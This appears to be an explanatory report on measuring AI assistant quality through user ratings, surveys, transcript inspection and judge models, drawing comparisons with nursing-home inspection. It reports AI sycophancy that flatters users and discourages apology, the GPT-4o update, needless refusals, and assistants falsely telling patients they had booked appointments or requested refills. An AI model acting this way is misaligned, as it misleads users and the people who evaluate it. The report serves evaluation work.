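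After discussing a real conflict with the flattering model, people rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who had used the critical one. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or make amends, and in the imagined quarrels the drop was 21% to 28%. Yet across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher.

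Rewording the question may not help much, because participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A survey that asked whether the assistant was fair could therefore reward the same behaviour as a thumbs-up. Low ratings don't show that users are safe from flattery either. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but were swayed just as much.

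The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from being criticised. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people who declined to apologise may have been right. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. The finding about ratings is better supported, at least in the imagined quarrels, because forum users had already judged the person to be in the wrong and participants still gave the higher rating to the reply that said otherwise.

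### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem in real use. They define *disempowerment potential* as the risk that a conversation leaves a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not the user's own, or with actions that don't fit the user's values. They call it potential because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

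A Claude model classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Each kind of severe risk appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. Moderate risk was more common, especially in conversations on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried moderate or severe risk, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software.

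Sharma and colleagues checked whether users liked such conversations by examining a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for every kind of potential. The researchers point out that each rating covers a whole conversation, so it may not reflect what the user thought of the worrying part. It is also unknown how the same users would have rated a different reply. The researchers also say the pattern could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else's judgement, in which case the users may not have been making a mistake.

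The ratings are easier to interpret when the transcript shows signs that something went wrong. Conversations in which users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and then regretted it, received far fewer thumbs-up than average. But approval was above average in conversations where users had come to hold a false belief. Unlike users who regret sending a message, users who still hold a false belief don't know there is a problem to report.

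A reward model can be less biased than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had a Claude model answer each one 32 times. They then used a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best answer. Picking from more candidates had little effect on how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that this reward model would not have pushed an assistant strongly towards or away from disempowering replies.

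### Four biases in a thumbs-up

Nie and colleagues, whose version 12 scored well with the reward models but did not please users, also trained models to predict when a user would give a thumbs-up. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct training reward, for four reasons.

Users often give no thumbs-up when an assistant asks a clarifying question, but give one to the concrete answer that follows. Training on these ratings would therefore teach an assistant to stop asking. If it asks a woman who reports dizziness whether she has fallen, the question gets no thumbs-up, although it may be the most useful part of the conversation.

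People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thanks, so the prediction model learns to score pleasantries highly. The share of positive ratings differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so the model can predict ratings well by recognising the type without judging the reply. Earlier replies that pleased or annoyed a user also affect how they rate the next one.

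Ratings also need case-mix adjustment, because they vary by topic. Suppose users of any assistant give a thumbs-up to 90% of rated answers about recipes and 60% of those about medicines. An assistant whose rated answers are 80% about recipes and 20% about medicines would score 84%, and an equally good one with the opposite mix would score 66%.

Meta still used the predicted thumbs-up, along with the predicted chance that the user would write again within ten minutes, to help rank candidate replies for its training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies.

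Asking people to choose between two replies avoids some of the problems with thumbs-up ratings, since both replies answer the same message, but a single person's choice is noisy. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs. The reward model agreed with a randomly picked annotator 59% of the time before training and 59% to 60% afterwards. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its agreement with them rose from 67% to 71%. An evaluator who collects one choice per pair could therefore miss a real improvement. Adding annotators doesn't correct for flattery, however, because all of them may prefer the flattering reply.

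### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that the ratings reward and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

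User approval misled OpenAI again when it was deciding whether to release the update. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it chose to trust the users' response. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just been used in training, so the trial was a poor check on how that data had changed the model.

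OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But OpenAI also monitored user feedback over the weekend between release and withdrawal, and this feedback may have helped expose the problem. The company still considers ratings useful. It says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but doesn't make a similar claim about what a thumbs-up means.

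### Users cannot see what would have happened otherwise

Even a user who doesn't like flattery may misjudge how much an assistant helped, because judging this requires guessing how things would have gone without the assistant. The best direct evidence comes from an early 2025 study in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, paid experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%, according to a later update (METR, 2026). The developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points, which means they believed AI had made them roughly 20% faster.

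The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

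METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, avoids much of this by giving everyone the same task of speeding up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result depends on how fast the program ran, not on participants' impressions of their own speed. But the pilot compares two models with each other, so it cannot show whether people still overestimate what AI does for them.

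The evidence for that overestimate is one study with 16 developers. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) reported knowing of no other study that had measured both beliefs and effects for the same people. The survey's results also depended heavily on the question. The median respondent among 349 technical workers said that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had expected the speed estimates to be higher, since people use AI to quickly do things they would otherwise not have bothered to do. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimate and corrected, or overcorrected, for it.

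The woman would have to make the same sort of estimate to answer a survey question about how much the assistant helped her. She can say that she rang her pharmacist, but she may not know whether she would have rung anyway.

### Do satisfied patients fare better?

Medical researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether more satisfied patients have better health outcomes. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) followed nearly 52,000 American adults. The most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter, after adjustment for health and other characteristics. They were also more likely to be admitted to hospital and spent more on prescription drugs.

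Glickman and colleagues (2010) found the opposite among heart-attack patients at 25 American hospitals. Hospitals with more satisfied patients followed treatment guidelines more closely, and fewer of their patients died in hospital. A review of 55 studies by Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) found that better patient experience was mostly associated with safer and more effective care.

These findings could all be true. Glickman and colleagues compared hospitals, and a well-run hospital may both treat heart attacks properly and keep its patients informed. Fenton and colleagues compared individual patients, some of whom may be satisfied because their doctors agree to tests and drugs they don't need. Others may value their doctors more because they are seriously ill in ways the adjustment missed. None of these studies assigned satisfaction at random, which would be hard to do.

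Even if the favourable studies are right, they would not justify training an assistant on satisfaction. The hospitals' patients were mostly responding to care that staff had designed for other reasons. By Goodhart's law, the relationship may not hold once satisfaction is the target.

### Ask later, and ask about events

User reports, like outcomes, are more informative once people have had time to act on the advice and see the results. A man whom the assistant encouraged to confront his partner may need a month before he can judge that advice. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave their ratings before anyone had tried to put things right, and some users in Sharma and colleagues' data regretted messages after sending them, which shows that opinions can change. But waiting won't correct a user's false belief if nothing has happened to contradict it.

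The questions should concern particular events as far as possible, because "was it good?" invites a verdict on how the conversation felt.

| Instead of asking | Ask | Compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Was the assistant honest? | Did it say when it was unsure, and about what? | The transcript |
| Was it fair? | Did it mention how your partner might see the quarrel? | The transcript |
| Was the advice clear? | What did it tell you to do about the tablets? | The transcript |
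| Was the advice useful? | What did you do in the following week? | Pharmacy or appointment records, if the user agrees |
| Did it help? | Has anything turned out differently from what it told you? | Later outcomes |

Some evidence supports the question about the partner. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Asking users about something the transcript already records is still useful, because the transcript only shows what the assistant wrote, and users often miss or misremember it. If the reply warned the woman about stopping the tablets suddenly and she says it didn't, the warning failed, even though an inspector would have given the assistant credit for it.

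Goodwill can bias these answers too. Most of the questions Fenton and colleagues used were about how often doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time, and a patient may answer all of these from a general liking for the doctor. One safeguard is to ask about an event that the transcript shows did not happen. If many users say it did, their other answers deserve less trust. Event questions can also be gamed. A developer that trains on "did it say when it was unsure?" will get an assistant that expresses doubt about everything, so the evaluator has to check whether the doubts appear where the answers are in fact less reliable.

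Evaluators should keep the wording of their questions the same from one version of the assistant to the next. METR's questions about value were meant to measure much the same quantity, but the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 depending on the question. If an evaluator changed the question between testing two assistants, the new wording alone could produce a difference of that size, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

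### Reach the people who would not have answered

People who volunteer ratings differ from those who don't, and flattery makes the resulting bias worse. Suppose two assistants each have 1,000 users. Assistant A serves 900 well and gives the other 100 poor advice that they recognise as poor. Assistant B serves 800 well and gives the other 200 poor advice that is so flattering they are pleased with it. Suppose also that 2% of pleased users and 10% of displeased users leave a rating.

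Assistant A receives 18 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, for a score of 64%. Assistant B receives 20 thumbs-up and no thumbs-down, for a score of 100%. If every user gave an immediate rating, A would score 90%, which is accurate, but B would still score 100%. Better sampling removes the distortion caused by who answers, but the evaluator might find the 200 users B advised badly only by asking users later what happened.

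A low response rate can make a large survey nearly useless. Suppose an evaluator writes to 10,000 users, 2% reply, and 90% of those are satisfied. The true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 1.8%, if none of the silent users were satisfied, to 99.8%, if all of them were. Another evaluator writes to only 200 users but keeps reminding them until 80% have replied, and 90% of those are satisfied. The true share among the 200 must then lie between 72% and 92%, and sampling error widens that range by a few points for users as a whole. The second survey gives a much narrower range even though it has fewer replies, 160 against 200. METR, which got replies from about 2% of the people it emailed, warns that its results may suffer from significant selection bias.

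The people who volunteer ratings can also change over time. In the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, disempowerment potential became more common during 2025, but they could not tell whether Claude's behaviour or the mix of raters had changed. For example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will press thumbs-down over a wrong answer, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

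The evaluator should draw the sample at random from everyone who started a conversation, including people who have since stopped using the assistant, and contact them outside the chat. If the assistant itself decides when to ask for feedback, training can teach it to ask after cheerful conversations. American hospitals already use a survey like this, called HCAHPS. Starting two days after discharge, the hospitals or their contractors ask a random sample of patients about their stay, including how often doctors explained things in a way they could understand.

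### Use complaints as leads and keep ratings out of the reward

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often an assistant fails. Flattered users have no reason to complain, and a developer can lower the count by hiding the complaint form. But an individual complaint can reveal a type of failure that nobody had thought to look for.

Suppose three users complain that the assistant told them to stop a blood-pressure drug without warning them about the danger of stopping suddenly. The evaluator reads the three transcripts, writes down what they have in common, and searches for it in a random sample of 10,000 conversations about medicines. If 40 contain it, the rate is 0.4%, which the evaluator could not have calculated from the three complaints alone. The evaluator can use thumbs-down ratings as leads in the same way. Nobody should be paid or promoted for keeping complaints low, since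 the easiest way to do that is to discourage users from complaining.

User ratings should stay out of the training reward. Meta and OpenAI both used them because they are plentiful, and both had problems, although other things had also changed, so neither case isolates the effect of ratings. A developer that wants to learn from ratings can have experts review the conversations that users disliked and write better replies, so that the training data reflects the experts' judgement rather than the user's mood. This is slower, and it loses information about what ordinary users like.

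Ratings can still inform the decision to release a new version, although a rise in ratings is not a reason to release it, as OpenAI discovered. A fall is a reason to investigate, but not necessarily to stop the release, because an assistant that has become more candid with users about their quarrels may well get fewer thumbs-up.

### What users know better than inspectors

Evaluators should still ask users rather than rely only on experts, because no expert can decide a user's aims for them. The woman with the dizziness may look after a small grandchild, and may care more about staying steady on her feet than about getting her blood pressure as low as possible. A good assistant would help her raise that with her doctor. An inspector whose rubric rewards persuading patients to keep taking their tablets would misjudge what she needed and mark the assistant down.

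Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering that person, however good its intentions. The same reasoning applies to anyone who writes a standard for the AI. Sharma and colleagues classify regularly delegating significant decisions as moderate disempowerment potential, but they accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. Some of the thumbs-up on those conversations may come from users who wanted a decision made for them and were right to be pleased when they got it.

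Users also quickly notice when an assistant lectures them or refuses a request for no good reason, which a grader worried about safety might reward as caution. Nie and colleagues describe a condescending tone as a common complaint about AI assistants. Meta tracked both problems as it revised its chat models. Needless refusals on prompts from real users fell from over 20% to under 5%, and the share of replies with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. A model did much of this grading, but somebody first had to decide to count these behaviors as failures, and they would not have been measured with a rubric consisting mainly of required warnings.

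This authority covers what the woman wants and whether she understood the reply, but not whether the assistant was right about the drug or how she would have managed without it. An evaluator can respect it by judging the assistant's conduct against what users said beforehand they hoped for. If a user later says she got what she wanted and an inspector still objects, the inspector should have to specify the harm.

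Flattery sometimes harms people other than the user. When an assistant tells a man that his partner is plainly in the wrong, she is harmed too, but no survey of the assistant's users will reach her.

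## Inspecting the conduct itself

An inspector who reads transcripts can notice harm to people whom a survey of users would miss, such as the partner a user is quarrelling with. Inspectors can also see what went wrong, which can't be learned from a thumbs-down or a nursing home's fall rate. American nursing homes offer unusually good evidence on how well inspection works, because state inspectors visit nearly all of them about once a year and economists have compared the resulting ratings with residents' survival.

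### How inspectors examine a nursing home

State agencies inspect nursing homes for CMS. CMS's instructions for certifying new homes follow the standard process where possible. They divide the inspection into six parts: preparing offsite, entering the home, drawing up an initial pool of residents, choosing a sample and assigning it to inspectors, investigating, and deciding whether the home complies (CMS, 2026).

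*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) describes how nursing homes are inspected. A team of up to five trained inspectors, including at least one registered nurse, spends an average of 4.9 days in the home. They meet the managers, tour the building and choose residents for in-depth interviews. They then investigate particular concerns by observing conditions, reviewing the home's practices and talking to residents and staff. Indiana's state guidance gives the most weight to concerns that come from observing and interviewing residents. A home can't edit what inspectors see and hear the way it can edit an assessment.

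Inspectors can cite a home for more than 200 kinds of violation, and they grade each one by severity and scope. From lowest to highest, the severity levels are potential for minimal harm, potential for more than minimal harm, actual harm, and immediate jeopardy to a resident's health or safety. The scope can be isolated, a pattern, or widespread. One broken call bell and a building where no call bell works would be the same violation with different scopes. According to the Long Term Care Community Coalition's *A Guide to Nursing Home Oversight & Enforcement* (2021), inspectors record the two grades as a single letter.

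Between 2013 and 2019, the average nursing home inspection found 5.5 violations. The home must then submit a plan of correction saying how and by when it will fix each violation, and inspectors return up to three times to check. A home that hasn't corrected everything within six months risks losing its Medicare and Medicaid contracts. CMS publishes the list of violations and a redacted version of the inspectors' notes.

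In July 2026, CMS told states to give some nursing homes a shorter inspection starting in September. CMS's *Nursing Homes* explains that the inspection budget has stayed at $397 million since 2015 and that the agency wants to spend more of it where residents are at greater risk. About 12% of homes qualify. The shorter inspection takes roughly half the time and uses fewer inspectors and a smaller sample of residents, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care.

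A smaller sample is more likely to miss a problem. If a problem affects 5% of residents, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one affected resident, and a sample of 10 has a 40% chance. Inspectors extend the visit if they find a safety concern, but the smaller sample may not reveal it. CMS (2026) requires five stars overall, accurate data and no recent citations for harm before a home can qualify. The star rating is a weak safeguard because five-star homes fail to report serious falls about as often as one-star homes.

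### What the ratings predict

Chen and Dillender's *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (2025) examined how more than 15,000 nursing homes behaved around inspections between 2014 and 2019, using payroll data for 2017 to 2019. It compared the days around each inspection with ordinary days at the same home. On the day before the inspection ended, nurses worked 8.0% more hours than usual and nurse assistants 3.4% more, mostly because homes gave their own employees extra shifts. Admissions fell by as much as 9%, and temporary discharges rose by as much as 4%. Nearly all the extra discharged residents went to hospital and then returned to the same home within two weeks. More residents also received vaccinations.

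Staffing and admissions returned to normal the day after the inspection ended. Staffing had risen more in for-profit homes and in homes with poor earlier ratings. Inspectors therefore see better staffing than residents usually get, and a home that barely meets a standard during the inspection may violate it for the rest of the year.

The ratings could still put homes in the right order. Chen and Dillender tested this using deaths within 90 days of admission. Healthier people may choose better-rated homes, so comparing the homes' death rates directly would be misleading. But patients tend to choose a home near where they live, and some happen to live closer to a highly rated home than others do. Patients' predicted risk of dying, based on their age, illnesses and other characteristics, was about the same wherever they lived, but their actual death rate was lower if a highly rated home was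 relatively close.

Chen and Dillender estimated from 5.6 million cases that going to a home with an above-median rating lowered 90-day mortality by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of about 15%. The difference lasted for at least a year. Strictly, the estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depends on distance. It also doesn't show that the things inspectors check keep people alive, because good management could improve both the rating and survival.

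The ratings explained 10.3% of the variance in homes' effects on mortality, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the better-rated of two randomly chosen homes is also the safer one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful to a regulator deciding which thousand homes to focus on, but not much help to a family choosing between two. Inspectors also check things that have little to do with survival, such as food and residents' quality of life, so mortality is only a partial test of their work.

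The link between rating and mortality was weaker, and not statistically significant, in the quarter of homes that raised staffing most during inspections. An earlier study by Olenski and Sacher found almost no correlation between survival and homes' inspection stars, which combine routine inspections with complaint investigations. Chen and Dillender point out that complaint investigations vary in scope and depend on who complains. An evaluator who compares assistants should therefore give each one the same inspection and separately report findings that began with a complaint.

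### Does inspection reward paperwork?

A common objection to inspection is that it rewards providers for good documentation instead of good care. Chen and Dillender's results on citations give the objection some support. For each of 14 kinds of citation, they compared homes that received it with homes that never did.

When inspectors cited a nursing home for not having a registered nurse on duty at least eight hours a day, the home became over five percentage points more likely to comply, which cut its violations by more than 40%. The improvement lasted at least two years. Homes also improved after citations for lacking a qualified social worker, having poor vaccination policies, updating residents' assessments late and sending assessment data to the state late. But citations for not having "enough nurses" didn't raise nurses' hours, and citations for unnecessary restraints didn't reduce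 their use.

Two of these improvements consist of filing forms on time, while residents who were needlessly tied down or sedated gained nothing. Inspectors can confirm some corrections by reviewing documents offsite, under a procedure that CMS revised in March 2026, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *QSO-26-03-NH*. But having a registered nurse on the ward and giving vaccinations are both forms of care. Residents of better-rated homes also live longer, which would be hard to explain if inspectors rewarded only paperwork.

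Chen and Dillender suggest that precise criteria work better because a home that doesn't improve can expect another citation, whereas under vague criteria it can argue about what "enough" means. Larger penalties also seem to help, though the evidence is indirect because the data didn't include fines for individual citations. Pressure ulcers appeared to decline after homes were cited for them, even though the criteria are fairly vague. Inspectors usually grade these violations as severe, which brings larger fines. Homes mostly fixed only what inspectors had cited, and the citations had little effect on other aspects of care or on nearby homes.

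### Write a standard that is precise about the right things

Like paperwork in a nursing home, a sentence such as "please consult a professional" can satisfy an inspector without helping the user. If a standard requires only a warning, assistants will meet it by adding one. The criteria should precisely describe conduct that is hard to imitate with a stock phrase. Making them vaguer wouldn't solve the problem, because vague citations changed little in nursing homes.

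| Too vague | Precise, but a stock phrase is enough | Precise and harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the user's safety seriously | Warns about side effects | Asks whether she has fallen, and changes its advice if she has |
| Is fair to both partners | Says that every quarrel has two sides | Describes how the partner might see this quarrel, and says what it can't judge from one account |
| Gives responsible financial advice | Says that investments can lose value | Asks about debts and when the user will need the money before suggesting a product |

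Evaluators can start from the standards that developers publish, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both consist mostly of general principles, so an evaluator has to turn them into items that two inspectors would mark the same way. Because each document reflects its developer's view of good conduct, an outside evaluator may also want to add items that the developer left out.

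The evaluator must also decide whether to write criteria for each case or use the same ones for every conversation. Case-specific criteria can name the exact drug and danger, but writing new ones for thousands of real conversations is impractical. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), developed at Amazon, applies the same 102 criteria to every conversation. The paper notes that only 14% of the criteria in HealthBench, the medical test with physicians' rubrics, can be reused in other conversations. *MedPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Some of its 105 items apply to every medical conversation, and others only to certain kinds of consultation, such as advice on medication.

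### Draw the sample

Inspectors should choose the conversations themselves, at random, from all those users had in a given period. If the developer chooses, the inspectors learn only how the assistant behaves in conversations the developer wanted them to see.

Inspectors can learn little about rare failures even from a perfectly random sample. Suppose they read 400 conversations and find no severe failure. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.75%. The inspectors can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.75%, but an assistant that has a million conversations a month could still have up to 7,500 severe failures in that time. The upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations read. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, inspectors would have to read 3,000 conversations without finding a failure,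 and for 1 in 10,000 they would have to read 30,000. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every failure they read. If they miss a fifth of them, the limit for 400 conversations rises from 0.75% to 0.94%.

Inspectors can learn more from the same effort by reading more of the conversations where failure is most dangerous. If 1% of the million conversations are about stopping a medicine, a random sample of 400 will contain about four of them. Suppose the inspectors instead read 200 conversations from this group and 200 from the rest, and find severe failures in 10 of the medicine conversations (5%) and none of the others. They can estimate that the assistant fails severely in 500 of the 10,000 medicine conversations each month, or 0.05% of all conversations. They have to weight each group by its true size, because dividing the 10 failures by the 400 conversations read would give a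 rate fifty times as high. The other conversations could still have a failure rate of up to 1.5%, because the inspectors read only 200 of them.

Simulated conversations, in which a model plays the user, can't show how often failures happen in real use. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients poorly predict how real people fare. But an inspector knows the whole story behind a simulated case, including what the patient didn't mention. In *PatientAgentBench*, the judge models can read the patient's full background, while the assistant sees only a medical record and has to ask for the rest. If a seventy-year-old woman asks for a repeat prescription and doesn't mention that she is dizzy, a real transcript will seem to show a routine request that the assistant handled well. In a simulation, the inspector knows about the dizziness and can see that the assistant never asked how she was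 getting on with the tablets.

Vatanparvar and colleagues ran 1,200 such cases with each of ten models and often found this failure. Nearly all the models recognised obvious emergencies. But when a patient with a complicated medical history made an administrative request, the models often carried it out without asking about symptoms. They adequately judged how urgently the patient needed care in 32% to 88% of conversations, depending on the model.

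The patients' personalities affected the results more than anything else the researchers varied. The assistants judged urgency worst for sceptical, stoic and terse patients, and for GPT-5.5 the gap between the best and worst personality was 0.79 points on a five-point scale. Since 53% of the simulated patients were cooperative, the average probably overstates how well the assistants perform if real users are more difficult.

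### Read what the assistant did as well as what it said

Assistants increasingly act for their users, for instance by booking appointments or ordering medicines, but the conversation may not show whether they did so. *PatientAgentBench* gave each assistant 15 simulated tools and showed the judges every tool call and its result. The weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, often told patients that it had booked an appointment or requested a refill when it had done neither. Some Claude models repeatedly told patients that their appointment was on 2 July when it was booked for 3 July. Without seeing the tool calls, judges and satisfied patients would have marked these conversations as successes.

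The record can also make a poor conversation look good. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe two hypothetical assistants that both carry out their bookings without a technical error. One books an appointment without asking how severe the symptoms are. The other asks, notices a possible problem with the patient's medication and arranges an urgent call. A check of the tool calls alone would give both full marks.

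### Grade severity by what could have happened

The nursing home scale distinguishes actual harm from potential harm, but a transcript rarely shows whether anyone came to harm. An inspector of an assistant can instead ask what would probably happen if the user acted on the reply. For the woman with the dizziness, the grades might look like this:

| Severity | If she follows the reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
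| 1 | Minor inconvenience | The advice is sound but buried in three paragraphs of reassurance |
| 2 | Some risk of harm | It doesn't ask whether she has fallen |
| 3 | Serious harm is likely | It encourages her to keep halving her tablets to save money |
| 4 | Immediate danger | She mentions slurred speech and a numb arm, and it discusses side effects |

Evaluators can establish the scope of a failure more easily for an assistant than for a nursing home, because they can rerun the conversation with small changes and see when the failure recurs.

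The evaluator should report the number of failures at each severity level, because an average can hide the worst ones. *PatientAgentBench* gives a safety score of 1 out of 5 to any conversation in which the assistant misses emergency symptoms, invents patient data or fails to offer crisis resources in a mental health emergency. But safety carries only 2.0 of the 8.3 points of weight in the overall score. A conversation with a 1 for safety and a 5 for everything else would score 4.04 overall, which is higher than the average score of six of the ten models. Vatanparvar and colleagues warn that the overall score is not a safety test and that users of the benchmark should look at each part separately.

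### Clinicians as inspectors

Brodeur and colleagues show how clinicians can inspect real conversations. Three physicians from a panel of eight graded each of AMIE's transcripts, and the researchers took the median of their three grades. Some of the grading forms were designed for assessing medical trainees. No physician graded a conversation they had supervised.

At most 3 of the 98 transcripts received a borderline grade on any criterion. The few unfavourable grades were for incomplete questioning about past illnesses, family history or medication. In 43 cases, the physicians decided that leaving out family history was acceptable. A mechanical checklist would have counted those omissions as failures, so these cases illustrate what expert inspectors add.

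Using the median can obscure rare, severe failures. If two physicians give a conversation 4 out of 5 and the third gives it 1 because the advice was dangerous, the median is 4. The graders should therefore discuss any conversation that receives even one low grade for safety.

Another physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the advice might cause harm, or if the patient asked. None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped. By the same formula as before, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and the study had excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The supervisors added remarks in three conversations, in one case because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. A count of stopped conversations leaves out these problems, which is a good reason to record minor ones too.

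The physicians on the panel also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. To hide who had written what, the researchers cut each pair of diagnosis lists to the same length and put the plans in a common format. The graders guessed the source correctly 59% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. They found the overall quality similar but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Evaluators who compare two assistants should similarly disguise the responses, because experienced graders may recognise an assistant by its style.

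### What a judge model's flags are worth

Few evaluators can pay physicians to read thousands of transcripts. Automated auditing tools such as *PatientAgentBench* and *MedPI* instead use one model to play the patient and others to grade the conversation. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar and colleagues) graded 12,000 conversations this way, and *MedPI* (Fajardo and colleagues) graded 7,097. Grading models can also read real conversations.

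Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a severe failure, and a judge model catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 with failures and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, would be correct.

This judge is still valuable, because people can read 1,094 conversations instead of 100,000 and find almost all the failures. But its flags alone don't give a usable failure rate. It flags 1.09% of conversations, about 11 times the share that contain a severe failure. If another assistant fails twice as often, the judge flags 1.19% of its conversations. A slight tendency to flag longer replies could easily produce a difference of that size between two equally safe assistants. The same judge does much better on common faults. If 10% of conversations contain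 a fault, about 91% of its flags are correct.

People also need to check what the judge misses, which is harder. In this example, only 5 of the 98,906 unflagged conversations contain a failure, so someone who read 1,000 of them would probably find none. A more efficient method is to mix known failures, taken from confirmed complaints or written by experts, into the conversations the judge reviews. If the judge catches 190 out of 200, its sensitivity on such cases is 95%, give or take three percentage points. The judge may do worse on failures nobody has thought of.

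Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that passing a failed conversation is a more serious error for a judge than failing a good one. The first may lead a developer to release a broken assistant, while the second only causes a retry. They looked at customer service assistants, where a database shows whether each task succeeded. Judge models tend to give credit for a polished confirmation even if a booking failed.

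Quinn and colleagues used conversations with known results to improve the judge's written criteria. With the improved criteria, the judge passed 11.5% of failed conversations, compared with 17.3% under a standard set. That difference comes from only three conversations, and the judge's overall accuracy did not improve significantly, so the method is promising rather than established. It also requires cases with a known answer, such as whether an assistant booked a table, which can be checked in a database, and there is no such record of whether the assistant was fair to someone's partner.

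### When inspectors disagree

To check the judge models in *PatientAgentBench*, eight clinicians graded 75 conversations without seeing the judges' scores. On a five-point scale, the judges' scores were within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the aspect graded. The clinicians were within one point of each other in 63% to 93% of cases. They agreed least about how helpful the assistant had been (63%), and agreement was also low on whether it had judged the urgency correctly (70%).

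Agreement within one point is a lenient test. Two people who choose grades from 1 to 5 at random will be within one point of each other 52% of the time, or 78% if they choose only from 3, 4 and 5. The sampled conversations cover the whole range of scores, so 52% is probably the fairer comparison. But a one-point difference can still decide whether a conversation passes, because the pass mark is 3.

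The judges were also stricter than the clinicians, by an average of almost a full point on safety. Vatanparvar and colleagues consider this desirable in health care, since a strict judge is more likely to report a possible problem than to miss one. But the published pass rates therefore depend partly on the choice of judge. The researchers also revised the criteria after studying where judges and clinicians had disagreed, so agreement on new conversations could be lower.

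The two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also came first and second among the ten assistants. They may be the best models, but judge models are known to favour answers that resemble their own, and the study doesn't rule this out. *MedPI* also used judges from the Gemini 2.5 family and tested a model from that family. Fajardo and colleagues describe grading by human experts as an option their system supports. An evaluator can test for favouritism by having clinicians grade a sample of conversations from each assistant. If a judge gives its own family higher scores than the clinicians do, but doesn't do this for other families, it should not grade its own. Adding judges may not help, because Vatanparvar and colleagues found that weaker models made the panel less accurate.

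Nursing home inspection has a similar problem with consistency. The procedure deliberately leaves room for inspectors' judgement, and each state employs its own inspectors. Chen and Dillender therefore considered comparisons between states less meaningful and ranked homes only against others in the same state. CMS uses federal inspectors to check the states' work, and AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases FY2026 Guidance for Federal Monitoring Surveys in Nursing Homes* (2026) describes how the agency selects homes for these checks and reports on each state.

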